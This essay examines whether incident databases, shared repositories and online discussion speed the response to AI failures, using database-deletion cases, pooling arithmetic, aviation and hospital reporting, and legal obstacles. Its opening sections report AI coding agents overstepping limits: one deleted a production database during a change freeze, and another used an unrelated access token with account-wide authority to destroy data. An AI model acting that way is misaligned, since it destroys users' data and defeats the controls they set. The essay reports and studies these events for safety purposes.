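# Whether shared knowledge, open repositories and online discussion can speed the human response to AI risk

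## What a faster response would mean, and why shared knowledge might bring it

Many organisations run the same AI models with the same tools, so a failure at one can later occur at the others. The others remain at risk until people notice the failure, report it, work out its cause, warn others, and develop and deploy a fix. Researchers and companies have built public incident databases, collections of safety advice and discussion forums, partly to shorten this process. Few people have tried to measure how much time these resources save, or at which step.

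### One failure, three organisations

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. An agent with access to a company's live ("production") database can delete it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) compare three such cases in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. In February 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the database of the online course provider DataTalks.Club. In April 2026 another agent did the same to PocketOS, a start-up that writes software for car-rental firms. All three owners recovered their data, each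 from a layer that the agent could not reach.

The PocketOS case runs through all six stages of the response chain, the steps between a danger and protection from it. The deletion was easy to notice because it caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The founder, Jeremy Crane, reported it the next day in a long post on X. Diagnosis turned up two causes. The agent had got stuck on mismatched credentials during a routine task and had found, in an unrelated file, an access token with authority over the whole account. And Railway, the company hosting the database, immediately carried out any deletion requested through its programming interface, with no undo. Crane's post was also the warning. Railway then made the fix. Every deletion through the interface now waits 48 hours, and the customer can cancel it, as Abdelwahab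 explains on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The last stage, adoption, required nothing from Railway's customers, because Railway made the change on its own servers.

All this took days. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. The response looks much slower if it is counted from early March. By then Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, had published *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), a full account of his own disaster. His automatic backups had vanished with the database, and the remedies he listed included backup copies that the same command cannot delete. About seven weeks later, PocketOS's backups were on the same volume that the agent deleted. Nothing suggests that Crane had read the post,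 and he had no particular reason to. Railway already offered the 48-hour undo for volumes deleted by hand from its dashboard, but not for those deleted through its programming interface.

### Terms

Response time is the time from the first sign of a danger until most of those exposed have protection. Amazon's cloud division restored Grigorev's data in 24 hours, but that was recovery and protected nobody else. The first sign that agents could delete databases came no later than July 2025, and in November 2026 changes to the models had still not provided that protection. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the cause named in the report. In their version of the Replit case, the software's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes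 the records. Current models wiped the records in about half the sessions. In the control, where the tests use a temporary database, all 15 sessions kept their records.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Grigorev had both in one evening. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure by consulting a file that lists what already exists, and he had left the file on his old computer. Around ten o'clock he saw the agent creating many resources that already existed and stopped it, which was the near miss. Around eleven the agent, now working from the recovered file, ran the command that destroyed everything listed in it.

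Collections of AI failures differ in how they draw these distinctions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses three collections of news reports that define harm, risk and incident differently. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) separate harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible, and only 184 of their 487 records involve harm that happened. Many of the others are researchers' demonstrations, which are closer to the discovery of a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) than to an incident.

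Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems by combining what its members separately know. Three public resources might add to it: shared records, best-practice repositories and online discussion. Shared records, such as incident databases, hold accounts of what went wrong. The AI Incident Database files the Replit deletion as *Incident 1152*, and an editor's note there points to a similar case in which a Google tool reportedly deleted a user's files. Best-practice repositories are maintained public collections of recommended measures, methods or tools. The replications that Wang and colleagues released are an example, since any developer can run them against a new model before release, for between $0.54 and $47 a model. Online discussion is less structured. In the comments under Grigorev's post, one reader thanked him for his honesty and another asked whether he also blogged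 about the servers he wiped by hand. Crane's post and the replies to it are another example.

### The argument from collective intelligence

*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) makes the most general case for pooling knowledge. Yang and Sandberg observe that people who study global catastrophes, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI that does not share human values, mostly take them one at a time. Yet the outcome of nearly all of them depends on how well groups such as governments and scientific communities perform. Yang and Sandberg use "infrastructure" for anything that helps against many risks at once, and they compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps against every gust of wind without the walker having to foresee each one.

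Yang and Sandberg also object to the habit of treating such matters purely as coordination problems, like the prisoner's dilemma. Such models usually have few players, or few types of player, with fixed rules, and they draw attention to how groups fail. They would rather ask how a group can use information that no single member has in full. For example, a school of fish can follow a temperature gradient that no single fish can sense.

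The evidence cited on human groups comes from experiments and a contest. In experiments with small groups on many tasks, a single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance, and how members interacted mattered more than how clever each one was. The strongest evidence cited on speed is a contest to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team found them in under nine hours, using a scheme that paid people for finding balloons and for recruiting finders.

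That result is impressive, but it concerns only noticing and reporting. Finding balloons did not require anyone to argue about a cause, write a fix, or persuade thousands of strangers to install it. For those later stages, Yang and Sandberg mostly list what a group facing an evolving disaster needs: diverse solutions, quick feedback and the rapid spread of whatever works. They acknowledge that research offers no set method for forming a good collective, that most experiments concern routine tasks rather than emergencies, and that central control may suit cases where people must avoid a catastrophe above all else.

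The paper's own history bears on its thesis. Yang first posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where a reader liked the idea more than the academic field and thought the post lacked a connection to Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. The 2023 paper adds a passage on forecasting tournaments but does not credit the comment, so the addition may be a coincidence.

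Applied to AI failures, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. The relevant knowledge is scattered among people who do not routinely talk to one another.
2. Sharing brings it together in a form that others can use.
3. People with the combined knowledge make better decisions.
4. Those decisions come in time to matter.

There is good evidence that information about these events is scattered. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidate events. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records. At least 372 of the records, about three in four, therefore rest on a single candidate, as one would expect if no one channel held most of the information. A search of public sources cannot reveal how many events never reached any channel.

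Sharing does bring the pieces together, but some of them contain errors. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could open and had to correct 76 of them, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model. Two more conflicted with their sources. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-written summary, reports that Grigorev lost two and a half years of data, but he got it back the next day. A more serious problem is that reports tend to describe the outcome and seldom the mechanism, which people need to know to avoid the same accident.

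The most direct test so far of whether combined knowledge improves decisions used AI agents, not people. Wang and colleagues added a warning to what the agent read after each step, naming the hazard and its consequence, such as that running the tests would wipe the live database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% in one of them. With a note of the same length that left out the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%, and restating the rule against changes also left most of the harm in place. So specific knowledge given at the moment of decision can change the decision a great deal, while general reminders do little. People are probably not wholly different, but that is a guess.

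The fourth premise has the weakest support. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, incidents without an attacker, in which an agent does its task but misses an ordinary hazard, rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Much of that rise may reflect wider use of agents or keener reporting, and a catalogue of public reports cannot separate these from a rising failure rate. These factors less easily explain the results of 108 replications, in which five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, against at most 1% in the controls. There is some progress, since only older or weaker models could reproduce 23 of the incidents, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on a subset where the other five ranged from 15% to 35%. The experiment was not designed to show whether public reports contributed to the improvement or the models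 simply got better.

### Two rival views

Some people doubt that sharing knowledge about AI risk helps, because attackers can read it too. Defenders have to repair a flaw for nearly everyone, which takes longer than reading about it, and an attacker needs only one unprotected target. On this view, each published detail may well help attackers before it helps defenders. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their own registry, which spreads lessons that would otherwise stay isolated, can also make exploit research easier to find, so they leave out new attack code. The objection remains serious for flaws that an attacker can use, but it is much weaker where there is no attacker. That was the case for 62 of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' pool that did harm outside laboratories and tests. A warning about a shared database, for example, gives a criminal little to use.

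Others think that people already had the knowledge they needed, but too few have the time, skill and authority to act on it. A few maintainers, for example, look after much open-source software. The database cases support this view, because the safeguards or advice already existed. Kaya and colleagues used a script to run 22 typical mistakes against four database systems, and found that the minimum backup described in the vendors' own documentation reversed every loss of protected records. Railway had already built an undo feature. Grigorev reports that Claude advised him to keep his new project separate from the old one, but he overruled it to save perhaps five or ten dollars a month.

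Sharing can still help when there are too few people to do the work, because much of what people share is finished work. A tested fix saves the next team from writing its own, and a replication of an incident, which cost Wang and colleagues $3.28 on average to build, saves that team an investigation. But this argument for openness rests on saving labour rather than spreading news, and it favours repositories over discussion.

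### Where a saving counts

Some arithmetic with invented figures helps in judging claims about speed. Suppose a danger takes 300 days to pass through the response chain, and that better sharing makes each of the first four stages ten times faster but does not change the last two.

| Stage | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 | 6 |
| Report | 30 | 3 |
| Diagnose | 20 | 2 |
| Warn | 10 | 1 |
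| Fix | 30 | 30 |
| Adopt | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 300 | 192 |

Making four of the six stages ten times faster shortens the whole response by about a third, because those four stages took only 120 of the 300 days. In general, if part of the chain takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the total shrinks by the fraction *p*(1 − 1/*k*), a rule computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Here that is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, which saves 108 days. Even if people noticed, reported, diagnosed and warned instantly, 180 days would remain. Speeding up adoption alone by about three and a half times, from 150 days to 42, could also save 108 days.

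The proportions differ between dangers. Where a single company can change its own servers, as Railway did, adoption takes almost no time. Without the 150 days for adoption in the example, the same tenfold gain cuts the total from 150 days to 42, a reduction of nearly three quarters. Incident databases and public discussion should therefore help most where one party can protect everyone at once, and least where thousands of users must each act.

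The sum simplifies real events. Stages can overlap. For example, Grigorev was installing safeguards while Amazon's engineers were still working on his backup. Stages also affect one another, since a precise warning about the hazard may speed up adoption, and a flood of poor reports may slow down diagnosis. Harm is also not spread evenly across the days. If attackers can use the warning, the dangerous period is the one that follows it. In the example, that period lasts 180 days whether sharing is fast or slow, and faster sharing only moves its start from day 120 to day 12.

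## Noticing a danger sooner by pooling incident reports

A single failure can look like bad luck. People usually suspect a common cause only after several similar cases, and an organisation that relies on its own experience may wait a long time to see that many. The wait is shorter if its staff can also read about failures at other organisations.

### The pooling formula

Suppose that *n* organisations use similar AI systems. Each meets a certain failure at random, λ times a year on average, and a share *r* of the cases reaches a common record. Reports then arrive at a rate of *n*λ*r* a year, so the average gap between them is 1/(*n*λ*r*) years. If it takes *k* reports to reveal the pattern, the expected wait is *k* of these gaps:

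expected wait = *k* / (*n*λ*r*)

Suppose each organisation has a particular failure once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1), and people recognise it at the third case (*k* = 3).

| Who keeps the record | Reports a year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation that records every case | 0.1 | 30 years |
| 50 organisations that share every case | 5 | 0.6 years |
| 50 organisations that report a tenth of cases | 0.5 | 6 years |

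These are averages, and luck matters. The 50 organisations that share everything would still wait more than a year about one time in eight.

The number of members and the share of their cases they report affect the formula's result only through their product. Fifty organisations that report a tenth of their cases therefore learn no faster than five that report them all, and doubling the share reported has the same effect as doubling the membership.

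The other two quantities can change as well. Counting near misses raises λ. If ten near misses accompanied every incident (an invented figure) and people were equally likely to report either, the six-year wait in the table would fall to between six and seven months. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

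A detailed account lowers *k*, sometimes to one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites Carl Macrae's study of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk from that one case because public bodies had investigated it and published their findings. Most AI incidents have had no such investigation.

### Where the formula breaks down

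The formula holds only if organisations fail independently, and those that share a model may not. In the extreme case, all 50 use one model, and about once in ten years a bad update makes them all fail on the same day. The expected wait is then ten years instead of 0.6 years, because all 50 are waiting for the same update. When it comes, the pattern is obvious within hours, but there is nobody left to warn. Most real failures probably fall between this case and full independence. The three deletions of live databases, for example, each also required an agent to have the wrong permissions or files, so they came months apart and left time for a warning.

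One event can also look like several. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, it held 4,743 reports of 962 incidents, with up to 58 reports of a single incident. Someone counting reports could therefore mistake one widely covered accident for a pattern. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to prevent this. For each news report, the software retrieves the 150 others with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar facts, such as the people involved and the outcome, then estimates for each pair whether both describe the same event. A wrong estimate can create a false pattern by counting one event twice, or hide a real one by merging two events. Shared models make counting harder, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether one model's failure in many separate deployments is one incident or many.

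Conversely, reports of the same failure may look unrelated. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, explain that the name of the model or vendor is a poor guide to which incidents belong together, because a popular model is involved in incidents from many unrelated uses, while the same hazard can turn up in a product that uses a different model. So *r* is the share of cases that people both report and recognise as the same failure. If readers recognise only half of the reports, the six-year wait becomes twelve years.

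Delays in reporting also lengthen the wait. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the cases that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021 and a failure of Google's earthquake alerts from February 2023. Some of the older events had been in the news before an editor filed them, so the public could learn of them sooner. But even a one-year lag would more than double the 0.6-year wait of the best case in the table.

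### Four public collections

The AI Incident Database began in late 2018 as a spreadsheet. Its founder argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) that companies kept making the same mistakes because they had no collective memory of AI's failures. Anyone can submit a report, and people review each one (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). In practice, one person does much of the collecting. The database's leaderboard lists 902 new incidents for the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, 156 for all anonymous contributors together, and 93 for the next named person.

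The OECD, an intergovernmental body, relies on software instead. Its monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The editors of the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository accept public submissions and work mainly from news and trade media. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by risk, cause and severity, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*.

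| Collection | Size | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 6,173 reports in May 2026; incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July | McGregor; Atherton |
| OECD monitor | About 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | OECD |
| AIAAIC repository | More than 4,500 reports in mid-2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 incidents, all from the AI Incident Database | MIT |

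Adding or ranking these totals makes no sense, because some count press reports and others count events. Definitions of an event also differ, as Sidhu and colleagues show. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Its monitor also includes hazards, events that could lead to such harm. The AIAAIC definition covers potential harm, but only from events that become public. The near miss that Grigorev stopped at ten o'clock would qualify for the AI Incident Database, be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and count for AIAAIC only because he wrote about it.

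Incident reports need to be classified so that readers can find similar cases among thousands. Some schemes sort by harm. One from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may happen. Other schemes sort by cause. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, editors record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, and mark each label as known or potential. MIT has a scheme of each kind. Its causal scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. Its harm scheme divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

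Cause is the more useful of the two for noticing a repeated failure, but it is harder to fill in. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compared the fields of three early databases and found that they tended to cover an incident's sector or place but missed critical information about causes, impacts and responses. A hospital could find every healthcare incident more easily than every incident with the same technical flaw. Language models can now apply labels with little effort. Sidhu and colleagues write that no taxonomy covers the whole AI Incident Database, whereas MIT reports having sorted all the database's incidents by machine. But a model can only infer causes from what the article contains, and MIT's check against human experts, reported in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), is a pilot with ten incidents.

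All four collections depend heavily on journalism, directly or through one another. That makes *r* small, although nobody knows how small. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some of the incidents that occur, and that not all of that coverage reaches the database. Richards and colleagues add that the press favours surprising or controversial events and that the database's sources are almost all in English. The preference for surprise is a problem for a system that relies on repeated incidents, because the press may not report the third case of a dull failure, even though that case may reveal the pattern.

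An editor's choice of what to search for also affects the record. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. In the previous three months, when the database gained 109 incidents, Atherton was running similar searches of Balkan news for cases that editors had missed. These searches help people notice dangers by raising *r* where it was close to zero, but they also mean that a cluster of incidents in the database may reflect where somebody looked.

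For similar reasons, a rising count of incident reports does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The count can rise because AI fails more often per use, because people use it more, or because the media cover its failures more. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to have received more media attention recently but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

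Shares within a collection are a little easier to interpret. MIT finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of recorded incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Pooling does therefore reveal patterns that someone reading one deepfake story at a time could hardly measure, though banks and police may well have noticed this one first.

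### Does anyone learn from the records?

There is decent evidence that people catch failures that automated monitors miss. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The difference is partly because the generative-AI services were new. Nearly 46% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Also, a monitor can easily detect a server that has stopped responding, but a fluent wrong answer often goes unnoticed until a user complains.

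Engineers often had to pass those human reports from one team to another, and the generative-AI incidents took longer to resolve, averaging 1.12 units of time against 0.65 elsewhere (Microsoft does not disclose the unit). The monitors also produced a higher share of false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8% elsewhere. All these data come from one company, and most of the incidents were slow or failed services that injured nobody. The results are a good argument for giving users an easy way to complain, but they have less bearing on public databases, whose editors never see most of these complaints.

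A public record might still correct developers' expectations about what will go wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared those expectations with recorded harms. The team collected about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the unfilled template. The team used a language model to extract and sort the risks that developers did name, and sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database the same way.

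| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The gap on malicious use stands out. It made up 17% of the risks in academic researchers' frameworks, which was more than in developers' lists but less than its share of recorded incidents. When developers mention misuse, they can be vague. One video model's card lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which would not help anyone prevent a scam.

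Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot, and some of it probably is, but the two columns describe different systems. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, whereas about half of recorded incidents involve generated images, voices or video, which are the usual tools of impersonation. Newspapers also like to report scams, so the database may overrepresent them. The comparison shows that developers could learn something from the database, but not whether any of them have.

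In 2023 the database's editors began to tag official responses to incidents, hoping that developers would explain what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, were proactive, official responses from the company responsible. Most of the others were reactions from victims, campaigners or lawmakers, or remarks that companies had made to journalists and regulators. Even the five lacked the technical detail that another developer would need. For instance, in a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist and sexist messages within a day of its launch, Microsoft promised to improve without explaining what it would do differently.

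Other people did more. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of classmates, parents organised, the police investigated, the state committed to new laws and members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. Detroit's police changed how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Nothing suggests that anyone learned these lessons from a database. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database is currently more useful for studying how society responds to AI failures than for preventing technical ones.

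A smaller piece of evidence is more encouraging. Michael Feffer and colleagues used the AI Incident Database in an undergraduate machine-learning course in 2023. According to Richards and colleagues' summary, they found that it improved students' understanding of AI harms and their sense of urgency. This finding is limited to a change in students' attitudes in a classroom.

The other comes from Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors the database. As Kornilova and colleagues describe it, a language model writes a short statement of what each failed system was meant to do, and another for each system that a client plans to use. Software then compares the statements by meaning. For example, a client who plans to use one coding assistant can learn that a different one produced unlicensed code. Clients who would never have searched the database can therefore see relevant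 incidents while they can still change their plans. Kornilova and colleagues report no measured effect, and they warn that a system without a match may still be risky.

None of these studies measured whether an incident database reduced repeat failures. The closest evidence is still Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which specific warnings reduced harm by AI agents. A direct test would not be very difficult. Trustible or a similar company could send matched incidents to a random half of its clients' projects and compare later failures per use in the two halves.

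Some well-known failures keep recurring. At least nine of the incidents in Atherton's list for May to July 2026 concern AI errors in court documents, usually invented cases or quotations, and four of their titles mention sanctions against lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers now write with AI, so the rate of errors per filing may even have fallen. But the legal profession already knows about the problem, so slow detection is clearly no longer what delays the response.

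When slow noticing does delay the response, first-hand reports would help by raising *r* and, if detailed enough, lowering *k*, but the databases mostly lack them. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) calls for such reports and for somebody to validate and investigate them. The companies that run the systems are best placed to write them, but their reports of harm can be used against them in court. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded one of these databases, concedes that after eight years the network of companies and governments sharing incident data "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

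## Getting companies and governments to report

So far, governments have done more to require companies to report AI failures than to protect the people who write the reports.

### Four choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists seven ways in which reporting systems can differ and studies nine cases from safety-critical industries. Four choices matter most for speed: whether reporting is compulsory, whether near misses count, who receives the reports, and whether the public sees them.

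The law can require reports from companies that would otherwise stay silent, and set a deadline. But lawmakers have to define in advance what companies must report, and a death is easier to define than a strange answer from an AI system. Voluntary reporting can catch problems that nobody thought to define, but only if people are willing to report them. CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind one of the harm schemes, therefore argues for both mandatory and voluntary reporting, plus a way for the public and journalists to submit reports.

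In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, proposes a similar split. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but could choose whether to report near misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that sweeping requirements would burden developers and might yield little useful information. He would concentrate on critical incidents, which is close to what Jeanmarie would require companies to report.

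Reporting publicly also warns other people immediately. Anyone could read Crane's post about PocketOS as soon as Railway could. After a confidential report, other people aren't warned until the recipient passes the lesson on, but people tend to write more frankly when they won't be named publicly. The recipient can get some of both advantages by publishing the account without the names. It may need to wait longer before publishing details that would help an attacker.

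Near misses reveal a pattern sooner, and they usually leave nobody with a reason to sue. However, Sidhu and colleagues point out that a wider reporting duty means more reports and more work for companies and authorities, especially if people must read every report. In favor of a wider duty, they cite the argument that some harms look insignificant individually but become severe in total.

American aviation has tried sending reports to a regulator and to a body without regulatory powers. A regulator can order a fix, but it can also punish the person who reported the problem. People may report more to a body that can do neither, but that body must then persuade someone else to act.

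### A neutral recipient in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

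The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots and controllers were wary of it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over licences, took over the collection of reports. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with money from the FAA. A report goes through four steps:

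1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
2. Analysts with long experience of aviation read it, and may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
3. They remove the names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date.
4. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert whoever can correct it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. Many reports also go into a public database.

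The date stamp matters because the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension of a person who broke a rule unintentionally and sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Even when it applies, the FAA can still put the violation on record. The waiver is quite narrow, but it gives pilots a selfish reason to report their mistakes promptly.

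NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year recently, and has sent out thousands of alerts. The changes that follow an alert tend to be small and specific, such as an airport repainting a confusing taxiway marking or a publisher correcting an altitude on a chart. These changes are good evidence that reports reach people who can act on them, but much weaker evidence that the reports save lives, because training, cockpit alarms and accident investigation all improved over the same decades. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, since people choose whether to send one.

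### Hospitals collected more and changed less

Hospitals took up safety reporting on a larger scale. By the late 2010s, England's national system was collecting about two million reports a year, about twenty times as many as NASA's. But large numbers of reports have often brought little measurable improvement in safety.

A 2012 audit shows that hospital reporting systems can miss most cases of harm and lead to few changes. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined 293 cases in which hospital care had harmed a patient. Staff had reported 40 of them to their hospital's own system. The hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after five.

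Staff reported only about one case in seven, so the pooling formula gives a wait about seven times as long as full reporting would. The hospitals also made changes after only 5 of the 40 cases reported to them. If staff had reported all 293 cases and managers had responded at the same rate, about 37 changes would have followed, assuming managers could have handled seven times the work.

CSET says that because reporting in healthcare is voluntary, incidents go unreported and analysts cannot compare the data. Voluntary reporting cannot be the whole explanation, because NASA's system is voluntary too. Carl Macrae argued in a 2016 essay, *The problem with incident reporting*, that healthcare had copied aviation in collecting reports but neglected the investigation that makes them useful.

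Some arithmetic supports this view. If a report takes half an hour to read, 100,000 reports a year need about 30 full-time readers, and two million need about 600. Few health systems would pay for 600 experts to read reports, let alone follow them up. Many hospital reports also describe familiar events, such as falls, and one more report of a fall adds little.

The two industries also differ in who can fix a hazard. Every airline uses the same few charts and aircraft types, so one publisher or manufacturer can often remove a hazard for everyone. A medication mix-up may depend on how a ward stores its drugs and how many nurses are on duty, so thousands of wards would each have to make changes.

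AI has both kinds of failure. A flaw in a widely used model is like an error on a chart, because its developer can correct it centrally. An agent with too many permissions is more like a problem on a hospital ward. A reporting system for AI would probably work better for flaws in models, and it should pay people to read and investigate reports before it asks for more. Language models could do some of the initial sorting, but someone would still have to persuade a company to change its product.

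### Reports as evidence in court

In June 2026 McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, gave the law of damages as the main reason the hoped-for network had not formed. People who sue over an injury have to show harm, and he explains that cataloguing AI incidents means documenting harm. In American lawsuits each side can demand the other's internal documents before trial, a procedure called discovery, and a detailed, honest account of what went wrong would help the plaintiff's case.

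McGregor's chief example comes from social media. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over addiction to their products. About two thousand other suits were awaiting the outcome. The same reasoning may extend to chatbots, and several families and users have already sued AI companies. Many companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

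This explanation comes from one well-placed person, without data on how many companies withheld reports or why. It is consistent with Richards and colleagues' finding that the database contains few proactive company statements. Companies might also stay silent to protect their reputation, or because nobody has time to write a report.

Jeanmarie takes the opposite view of the legal risk, arguing that a company in court must show it acted reasonably, and that a record of learning from incidents is evidence that it did. Both arguments can be right, because the record helps a company that fixed the flaws it found but harms one that knew of a flaw and left it in place. Unfortunately, the unfixed flaws are the ones other users most need to be warned about.

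Aviation's bargain does not solve this problem. Pilots mainly feared the FAA, which could agree not to punish them, but AI companies mainly fear lawsuits by victims, whose claims no regulator can waive. Removing names would not help much either, because only a handful of companies make the leading models and a description of the product may identify the maker.

A legislature could restrict the use of safety reports in court and leave victims free to prove their cases by other means. Congress did roughly this for medicine in 2005, covering reports that hospitals send to registered outside organisations. For AI, however, one House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law might make developers more careful, but without some protection for reports it would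 also give them another reason not to write any.

McGregor recommends that companies first collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. For governments, McGregor recommends starting with security incidents and labeling them as such. Officials have collected software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that this serves companies as well as the public. Collecting data on harmful products is more contentious, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to do it is still disputed.

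The first step would make one company's products safer but leave the knowledge inside that company. The second is politically sensible, but it would miss much of what goes wrong. In Wang and colleagues' pool, most of the incidents that did real-world harm had no attacker, and the database deletions were not security incidents in the usual sense. However, McGregor wants governments to widen the collection once they have the capacity.

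### Antitrust

Companies that talk to their competitors also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict competition. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow down AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

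Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work did not need to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had told a recent hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for an exemption, or to each company slowing down on its own.

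The suit is about the pace of development. Warning a rival about a flaw differs from a joint slowdown because it should make products safer, while a slowdown could leave customers with worse ones. American courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. They would very likely apply the rule of reason to sharing incident reports. The legal risk grows if companies start discussing whether they should all delay a release.

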